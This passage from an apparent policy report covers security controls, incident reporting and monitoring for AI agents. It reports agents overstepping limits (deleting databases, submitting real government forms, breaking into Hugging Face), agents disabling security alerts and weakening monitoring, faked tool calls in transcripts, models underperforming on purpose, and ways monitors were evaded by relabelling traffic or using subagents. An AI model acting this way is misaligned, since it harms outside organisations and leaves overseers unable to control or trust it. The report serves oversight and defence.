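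Some stops should be automatic. A circuit breaker suspends an agent when it crosses a set threshold, such as twenty refused calls in a minute, without waiting for a person to confirm. Under the October practices, operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. A broken monitor raises no alerts, so a company that relies on one could mistake the failure for a period without incidents.

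Stopping an agent doesn't restore data it has already deleted. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. PocketOS lacked that separation, and its agent deleted the production database and the backups together. The hotel company should also rehearse stopping an agent, for example by starting a harmless run, revoking the key and timing how long the agent's calls keep succeeding.

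### What a smaller reach is worth

An invented example shows how much these restrictions might save. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that an attacker, or the agent itself, misuses the agent's access, and that misuse costs 50,000 euros for every system within reach. With an engineer's account, the agent can reach 40 systems:

0.02 × 40 × 50,000 = 40,000 euros of expected loss a month

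With its own account, limited to 4 systems, the expected loss falls to 4,000 euros.

This assumes that the restriction always holds. In practice, a firewall rule may have a gap, or an old key may still work. If the restriction fails in 10% of the cases of misuse, the agent reaches 4 systems nine times out of ten and all 40 the tenth time:

0.9 × 4,000 + 0.1 × 40,000 = 7,600 euros

The company still avoids 81% of the original loss, but 4,000 of the remaining 7,600 euros, more than half, comes from cases in which the barrier fails. If the barrier failed half the time, the expected loss would be 22,000 euros.

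By the same arithmetic, the security engineer could lower the expected loss to 5,800 euros either by cutting the agent's reach from 4 systems to 2 or by halving the barrier's failure rate to 5%. Cutting reach takes useful tools away from the agent, while lowering the failure rate requires only testing and repair, so the engineer should probably test the barrier first. Adding a second barrier helps even more if it fails independently. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time would then fail together 1% of the time, lowering the expected loss to 4,360 euros. If one configuration mistake disables both, the expected loss is still 7,600 euros.

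The 10% failure rate is also hard to measure, because it has to cover cases where something tries to get past the barrier, and a hijacked agent may try routes that ordinary work never uses. A year without trouble is therefore weak evidence that the barrier works. An average also doesn't show the worst case, which is a month when misuse occurs, the barrier fails and the company loses 2 million euros.

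### Anthropic's hardening programme

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Its Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring.

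Most of the measures were ordinary. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old infrastructure, tightened its isolated environments and improved its monitoring of individual machines.

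To do this, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had by early summer. Such criteria are a form of staged sequencing, but here new product work waited for the basics, while monitoring improved at the same time as they did.

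Anthropic's description is good evidence of how much work such a programme takes, since even a leading AI developer needed months and a large transfer of staff. It is weaker evidence of the benefit, because the company doesn't say how many accounts it closed or how many incidents it prevented. The programme also left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. After incidents in the summer, Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence for these.

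Anthropic did this work while its agents were already running. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, announced on 1 May, recommends doing it before agents are introduced. The prerequisites in its appendix include least privilege, expiring credentials, a sandboxed environment and regularly tested incident response plans. The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would almost certainly rule out overnight work on live servers.

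### The cost to usefulness, and the dispute over human review

Every restriction sometimes blocks legitimate work, and agents take so many steps that a small error rate adds up. If a run involves 200 tool calls and the policy engine has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing each one, the chance of a run without a wrong refusal is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 82%. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge a least-privilege system by its wrong refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents.

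Wrongly blocking an agent can also weaken security. An engineer whose agent gets stuck every morning will be tempted to give it broad access, which is one of the ways permissions grow. Anthropic notes that agents often look for another route when they can't complete a task, which may also cause trouble. The agencies' guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

But Assaraf told Help Net Security that requiring human approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents, because they couldn't carry out even basic investigation. He now lets them read freely within an approved scope, puts tighter checks on reversible changes, and still requires human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do wide damage.

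US officials at the October conference disagreed about human oversight of AI agents, MeriTalk reports. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would give AI agents minimal privileges, never an employee's own, and monitor them continuously while they do the work and report back. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop.

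Rojas has the better case on routine steps. Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all of an agent's permission prompts suggests that constant review soon turns into a habit of clicking "yes", whereas withholding a credential doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. But tight privileges don't prevent mistakes within permitted actions, so an agent that may issue refunds can still issue the wrong one. Rojas relies on monitoring to catch such mistakes, so his approach is only as good as the monitoring. Phogat's rule is safer for actions that nobody can reverse, and the joint guidance also requires human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action. The hotel company can let its agent repair tests all night in a draft copy of the code, and have an engineer read the changes before they go live.

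## Which incidents should be reported, to whom and how soon?

An engineer at the hotel-software company notices a booking for "Test Guest" in a real hotel's calendar. Overnight, the coding agent had tried to check its work on a test copy of the booking page. When the copy didn't load, the agent submitted the form on the hotel's live page, which was on the list of approved addresses. The logs can show all of this, but nobody will look at them unless the engineer thinks one stray booking is worth mentioning.

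*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026, the department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way. It processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

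### What counts as an incident

Both cases would probably count as control incidents under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October practices mentioned earlier from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The limit that an agent breaches may be implicit, so the hotel company didn't need to have written down "stay off live pages". The action also doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

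The definition covers only "significant" actions, which are harder to identify. A hotel can cancel one false booking in a minute, but 300 on a holiday weekend would make it turn away real guests. The three agencies leave a common severity score to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in advance.

A control incident is one that an AI system causes, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. The visa forms involved no conventional intrusion, and neither would an unauthorised payment.

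The security executive who wrote in TechRadar considers the exclusion of prompt injections from control incidents a blind spot, and the victim's loss is the same whether or not an injection caused it. The exclusion is also hard to apply on the first morning, when the engineer can't yet know whether a planted instruction caused the booking. The company should therefore use one internal form for any odd agent behavior and classify it after someone has read the log.

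If the company's proxy had blocked the live page, the attempt would probably count as a near-miss, but definitions vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) classifies events by their effects and defines a near-miss as any event that could have caused harm but didn't. The visa forms might be a near-miss under that definition and a full incident under the agencies' definition. Anyone who adds up reports from different sources will have to check which definition each one used.

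### Who can stop the agent

The engineer needs to know whom to tell and what will happen next. The October practices recommend clear indicators for incidents and near-misses, regular drills, and a written policy for responding to defined scenarios. The hotel company's policy could fit on one page. Anything that reached another organisation, touched guests' data or involved an agent getting around a block would go to the person on call immediately, and everything else would go to a weekly review.

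The person on call should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Suppose that stopping it costs 500 euros in lost work, and that letting a real incident continue would cost 50,000 euros. If stopping would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability p of a real incident satisfies:

p × 50,000 > 500, or p > 1%

An engineer who waits to order a stop until an incident seems likely will wait far too long. Most stops will turn out to be unnecessary, so the company shouldn't hold them against the person who ordered them.

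Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. The National Law Review lists the steps that the practices recommend between the two. The operator pauses similar agents and checks whether they did the same thing. It keeps records of the actions that its controls rejected as well as those that succeeded. People verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps with the analysis should come from a different family than the one under investigation. The operator then replays the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. The hotel company could do this by switching off the test page again and checking whether the agent can still reach the live one. Finally, someone documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

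### Who outside the company should hear first

The hotel should be told first, because it can cancel the booking and look for others. Under the October practices, operators notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach another target. They also share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' investigators.

The practices also include a channel for third parties to report problems, since an outsider may be the first to notice one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face told the public first, and OpenAI gave its account five days later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of a US bill on frontier AI.

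The hotel company should also tell its model vendor, which can check whether other customers' agents do the same thing. If the agent had exposed guests' personal data, the GDPR would separately require the company to notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours.

After meeting their legal duties, US developers are also asked to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

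### What the laws require

The new reporting laws mostly apply to companies that train the largest models, so they don't cover the hotel company. California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar legislation in New York and Illinois. In the EU's AI Act, Article 55 sets reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and Article 73 sets separate ones for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring.

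| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Individual reports are exempt from public-records requests |
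| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | The state, with an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | Developers' safety frameworks |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Certain unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, the appropriate authorities | Safety frameworks and redacted audit reports, from 2028 |
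| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Authorities must protect confidential information |

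Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. It gives them 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 73 will have little effect until December 2027, when the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

Some of these laws introduce incident reporting before independent audits. Illinois's act takes effect in January 2027 and requires annual audits from January 2028, according to the National Law Review, so reporting appears to start a year earlier. California requires reporting but not independent audits. An earlier version of its bill would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York's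 law doesn't require independent audits either. In the EU, the code of practice expects outside evaluation and incident reporting at the same time, and some high-risk products need an outside assessment before anyone can sell them.

The order in which controls were introduced in the US is therefore weak support for adopting them in stages. In California, at least, reporting came first because it was the part that survived political bargaining, not because legislators had concluded that audits depend on it.

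### What Washington is considering

The White House created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has called incident reporting a central priority and cited the visa forms as a reason to consider making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting process for developers. The task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but that instruction is hard to enforce without defining which events must be reported and when the time to report begins.

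The task force plans to consider audits without waiting for incident reporting. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the vice chair, Scott Kupor, has discussed outside security audits that the government could check. Leading AI companies had already signed a voluntary accord in late September that includes audits by an external firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

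Two bills in Congress would create federal reporting duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give designated developers seven days to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. It would cover attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and certain dangerous capabilities. It would also cover near-misses, but only where something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as luck or a third party's action, prevented serious harm. For example, if an agent nearly sent dangerous data to an outside server, the developer would have to report it as a near-miss if the server happened to be offline, but not if the developer's firewall blocked the connection. This limit would keep the number of reports down, but regulators would learn less about which safeguards work.

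The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the deadline as 72 hours. The bill would also require large developers to have their first independent audit within a year of enactment or 90 days of qualifying as large, whichever is later. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the very largest would also need a licensed verification organisation, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

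The FRONTIER Act would override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the override might survive and leave no reporting law in place. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

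### When the clock starts

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, under the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Neither deadline limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. The total delay has two parts:

delay = (detection − occurrence) + (notification − detection)

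In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar reports that the tip was sent on 18 July and went undetected for 72 days, until 28 September. Anthropic told the police in early October, and they criticised what they called a roughly two-month delay. Anthropic did not know about the tip for almost all of that time.

A stricter deadline would have made little difference. With 72 days to detect the tip and the full 15 days to report it, the police would hear after 87 days. Cutting the reporting deadline to 72 hours brings this down to 75 days. Halving the detection time and keeping the 15 days brings it down to 51. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because a false tip that hurt nobody would probably not have triggered either state's law.)

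Services Australia learned on 10 September that the OpenAI agent had accessed its Medicare portal on 18 June. The 84-day delay could have come from weak monitoring, slow lawyers or both, and each cause would need a different remedy. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

Incident reports should therefore give all three dates. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires the date of discovery but not the date of occurrence. The FRONTIER Act requires the date of the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A regulator would need the dates of both occurrence and discovery to work out how long a developer took to notice an incident.

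Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would make monitoring a condition of useful reporting, which is roughly the reverse of building the basics first. But a company can also detect incidents sooner with simpler tools. A daily list of every outside website where an agent submitted a form would probably have revealed the visa applications and the hotel booking, and it requires no judgement about the model.

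### Where to set the threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This may be because the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception only if the model uses it against its own developer. An agent can break into another company and take its data without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. Illinois's definition has similar conditions, so the same breach might not meet its threshold either.

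OpenAI notified EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. But the EU does not require an independent investigation of such an incident, nor does it require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that governments require reports of near-misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for more reliable ways to identify the agent responsible. A company that finds an intruder in its systems may not be able to tell whether it was an AI agent, or whose agent it was, so the company may not know whom to ask for the logs.

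The purpose of California's law, SB 53, is a good argument for lower reporting thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy while the risks are still uncertain. A law that requires reports only after death or injury will collect very little such evidence. The report also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

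Lower thresholds produce more reports for officials to assess. OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 200 moderate alerts a month. If each became a near-miss report that took an official four hours to assess, this one company's reports would occupy five officials full-time. A sensible rule would exclude alerts from the company's own tests, but writing such rules is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

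A mixed system could avoid some of this. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors to argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Reporting would be mandatory for serious incidents, including break-ins that injure nobody, while near-misses could be reported voluntarily until officials know which kinds are useful to report.

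### The fear of liability

A candid report states what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that this information would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but it would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The National Law Review's lawyers note that the October practices don't mention legal privilege, and advise companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Doing so may protect the company in court, but it can also keep the findings from the engineers and other developers who need them.

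Fines for failing to report are fairly small relative to a large developer's revenue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. Illinois can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer has a financial reason not to report an incident if it expects the report to lead to a costly lawsuit and doubts that anyone would otherwise discover the incident.

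One remedy is to protect those who report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* discusses safe harbours, which shield a company from legal liability arising from its participation in reporting, along with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it, although a plaintiff who obtained the same facts elsewhere could still sue. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could still use it to respond to a risk to public safety or national security.

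This last protection seems too broad. If a report revealed that a developer ran dangerous tests with an open internet connection, officials could help contain the immediate danger but might not be able to use the report to require safer tests. Developers would probably be nearly as candid if their reports couldn't be used in lawsuits but regulators could still demand repairs.

The best-known example of such protection is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it for the aviation regulator since 1976, collecting confidential reports and removing the details that identify the reporter. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The regulator gives up some minor penalties and in return learns about problems it would not otherwise have heard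 of.

The comparison with AI is limited because aviation's system protects individual pilots, mechanics and controllers, while the proposed bill would protect the company. An airline with poor maintenance still answers to its regulator when one of its pilots reports a fault. The closest equivalent for AI is protection for engineers who report problems. California and Illinois both prohibit retaliation against certain employees who report serious risks. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially but has no protection for whistleblowers. The hotel company can offer similar protection immediately by promising not to discipline anyone for reporting an honest mistake.

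### Missing reports and reports that change nothing

Hospitals have run incident-reporting systems for decades, with disappointing results. A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' systems had captured about 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients. Doctors had identified these events by reviewing patients' records. Staff had not recognised most of the missed events as something they should report. Hospitals also made few changes to their policies or practices after the events that staff did report.

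AI operators have one advantage over hospitals because software can file some of their reports. Every refused tool call or blocked connection can create an entry without anyone having to decide that it matters. But software files only what its rules detect, and the false hotel booking broke no technical rule, so the company still depended on an engineer who noticed it and thought it was worth reporting.

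The number of reports is also hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer's reported sandbox escapes can fall because it trained the model to stop trying, or because the model now tries only when nobody is watching. Both would look like improvement from outside. Aviation's voluntary reports have a related problem. Pilots choose what to send in, so a rise may mean more hazards or more willingness to report them. Regulators should use such reports to find causes, and use audits or other checks to estimate how common the problems are.

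To find an incident's causes, someone has to be able to ask further questions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, holds about 1,600 incidents, and the analysis found none that had been investigated by anyone with the power to demand answers. The FRONTIER Act would not change this, because it gives officials no power to subpoena documents about an incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow subpoenas, but only to check or enforce compliance with the act.

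In aviation, one body receives confidential reports and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can compel evidence. The US government tried a similar arrangement for cybersecurity in 2022 with the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its 2024 investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft Exchange, an email system, identified root causes and led to changes. But the board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during another investigation. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near-misses. It also recommends that developers plan how to fix the failures and that someone check that they carry out those plans.

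### Passing the lesson to other developers

Reporting an incident to a regulator may not stop another developer from repeating the same mistake soon afterwards. Some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to or manipulation of their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement works in practice unclear. An incident in which an agent fills in the wrong form doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories, although it might reveal a vulnerability in the test setup.

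MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to establish a community where organisations can exchange lessons from incidents, and to convene a group on monitoring and containing agents. Companies can often share useful lessons without including the details that make them nervous. The hotel company could describe its false booking without naming the hotel or the vendor. It could say that a test page failed to load, the agent looked for a substitute, and the approved list included the live site. Another company could then switch off its own test page and find out that afternoon whether its agent does the same.

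## What do evaluations and monitors need from the baseline controls?

Switching off a test page to see what an agent does next is a small evaluation. Suppose the hotel-software company runs it twenty times, and the agent never touches a live page. A few days later, someone proposes letting the agent work on live servers overnight. The test result supports this only if the company is still running the same model with the same tools, and if the agent held back from the live page rather than crashing at the first step. The company can check both in its records, which it needs because the test score doesn't show either. Even then, twenty clean runs are weak evidence, because an agent that goes to the live page 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all twenty.

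The table lists what each advanced tool needs. A need is strict if nobody should base a decision on the tool's result unless the need is met, and helpful if meeting it only improves the result.

| Tool | What it needs | Strict or helpful | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Recorded model version and settings | Strict | The score may belong to a different model |
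| | Sealed environment | Strict for dangerous tasks | The test may harm outsiders |
| | Full transcripts | Strict | A broken tool looks like a lack of skill |
| | Reports of past incidents | Helpful | Testers overlook known failures |
| Monitor | Complete logs of actions | Strict | Some activity never reaches the monitor |
| | The agent's reasoning text | Helpful | The monitor misses more |
| | Power to block | Strict for irreversible actions | The alert comes after the damage |
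| | Someone who answers alerts | Strict | A flag changes nothing |
| Interpretability probe | Controlled access to the model's internals | Strict | Researchers have nothing to read, or thieves can read it too |
| | Known incidents to test against | Strict | Nobody knows how often the probe is right |
| Audit | Records the audited party could not edit | Strict | The auditor may only repeat the company's account |
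| | Interviews with staff | Helpful | Auditors take longer to find the right records |

### Evaluations

An evaluation score describes one version of a model with particular tools, safeguards and time to reason, and developers change all of these often. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside evaluators mostly test a model over the internet, so they don't see how it interacts with the developer's own systems. The hotel company has a similar problem if its vendor updates the model without notice. The company should record the version at the start of every run and repeat the test after a change.

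Sealing the test environment protects the evaluation result as well as people outside it. An agent with internet access may find the answers online, in which case its score measures how well it searches.

Transcripts matter most when a score is low. The model may lack the skill, a tool may have failed, or the model may have refused the task. Someone who reads the transcript can usually tell which, but deliberate underperformance is harder to spot. Charnock and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform, could do so in ways that evaded even monitors built to catch it.

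Newer models also recognise artificial tests more easily than older ones did, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. One of OpenAI's remedies is to take real conversations from its logs, remove identifying details and have different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate model simulates the tools' replies, using recorded tool calls and a snapshot of the code. A company without such records couldn't build this kind of test. Artificial tests can still help a company choose between two models, because models that scored better on one of these tests also tended to behave better in real work. But the scores may misstate how often either model will misbehave.

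### Monitors

In March 2026, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitors from inside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe two of the weaknesses the researcher found. Changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from another program, so the monitor would probably skip it. The monitor also missed everything done by subagents, the helpers an agent starts. Both faults lay in how the company labelled and routed traffic, so a more capable monitor wouldn't have fixed them.

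The contents of the log also affect recall. METR found that average catch rates rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor gains more from extra computing time when it has the reasoning text. The table still lists this text as helpful rather than essential, because a monitor that sees only actions and catches about half of the harmful ones is worth having.

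Monitors need old records of memory writes as much as investigators do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a planted document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and, weeks later, changes how the agent handles an unrelated task. Neither session looks unusual, so a monitor has to connect the two to detect the attack.

Monitors also need a control that can stop a flagged action in time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an imaginary AI developer based on public documents. They question whether a monitor with a 30-minute delay can keep up with an agent, and warn that such delays can make otherwise sound controls ineffective. An agent can delete a database in seconds, though a late alert is still useful when an action is easy to undo. After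 its incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic introduced a system that immediately blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts the people in charge, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

An alert has to reach someone with the authority to act. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand an agent's deployment but none that could cut it back, although developers may have one internally. An agent can also disable alerts because of how it interprets an instruction. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts.

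A monitor needs access restriction as well as logs, because the agent must not be able to change the monitor's settings. An agent that repairs login tests, for example, does not need permission to change them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset.

### Interpretability probes

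Researchers need to read a model's internal activations to run a probe. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker with this level of access might steal the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. A developer should therefore limit and log this access before letting researchers in. The hotel company can't see inside its rented model, so it has to rely on whatever probes its vendor runs.

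Researchers also have to test a probe on sessions where they already know what happened. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score by gaming a test instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Suppose a probe flags 95% of sessions with cheating and 1% of sessions without it. If one session in 1,000 involves cheating, then out of 100,000 sessions the probe will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one alert in twelve is real. Researchers need confirmed cases to estimate those rates, and incident reports are a natural source of them.

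Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes the related argument in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should test their methods on objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals. He cites an Anthropic study in which a simple method worked better than more complex ones.

Investigators may also need access to the model itself. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR's 91-page report doesn't mention activations or interpretability. Henry concludes that the model's internals went unread, not that they were unreadable, but accepts that the tools for reading such a complex episode are still at an early stage. Developers could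 at least keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident, with strict limits on who may use it.

### Audits

Auditors need records that neither the company nor its agents could have rewritten. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because machines had reset or stopped early. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained faked tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs did not match what the agents had done. A proxy's separate record of network traffic would help expose such gaps and fakes.

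*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists incident records, logs, monitoring systems and model evaluations among the sources a company's internal auditors could use.

Good records also affect what outside auditors can publish. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors who will work with some of its internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that an alert went unanswered for a day, Apollo may need a log entry before it can publish that.

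### Coverage, recall and response

A monitor prevents harm only if it sees the harmful act, flags it, and a person or an automatic block stops the act in time. If these three factors are independent, the chance of stopping a harmful act is:

P(stop) = coverage × recall × timely response

Timely response is the share of flagged acts stopped before they do harm. The invented figures below describe two companies and what each would gain from two possible improvements.

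| Situation | Coverage | Recall | Timely response | Chance of stopping the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy logs, good monitor | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| The same, with a better monitor | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| The same, with better logs instead | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Good logs, weak monitor | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| The same, with complete logs | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
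| The same, with a better monitor instead | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The company with patchy logs gains little from an almost perfect monitor, because 40% of its agents' activity never reaches the monitor. Completing the logs would likewise add almost nothing at the company with the weak monitor. Each company should fix its weakest factor, which is logging (a baseline control) for the first and the monitor (an advanced tool) for the second.

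This follows from the formula, because an extra percentage point on one factor raises the result by the product of the other two, and that product is largest for the weakest factor. With patchy logs, a point of coverage adds 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 points to the chance of stopping the act, while a point of recall adds 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Coverage is therefore the better purchase here unless a point of it costs more than one and a half times as much as a point of recall.

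The assumption of independence is often wrong, because harmful acts may cluster in activity the monitor doesn't cover. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of activity but only half of the harmful acts. With a recall of 0.90 and a 0.80 chance of a timely response, the chance of stopping a harmful act is 0.36, not the 0.68 that independence would imply. For example, OpenAI's very high coverage of its coding traffic did not help with the Hugging Face break-in, which began in evaluations that the monitor didn't cover.

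Developers publish too little for outsiders to do this calculation with real figures. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that they report the share of model output they monitor, the delay before they detect an attack, the share of simulated attacks that reaches a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. The last two figures matter because later filters can discard what the monitor flagged. If a monitor flags 90% of simulated attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive, the process catches about 65%.

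### How reliable the tools are now

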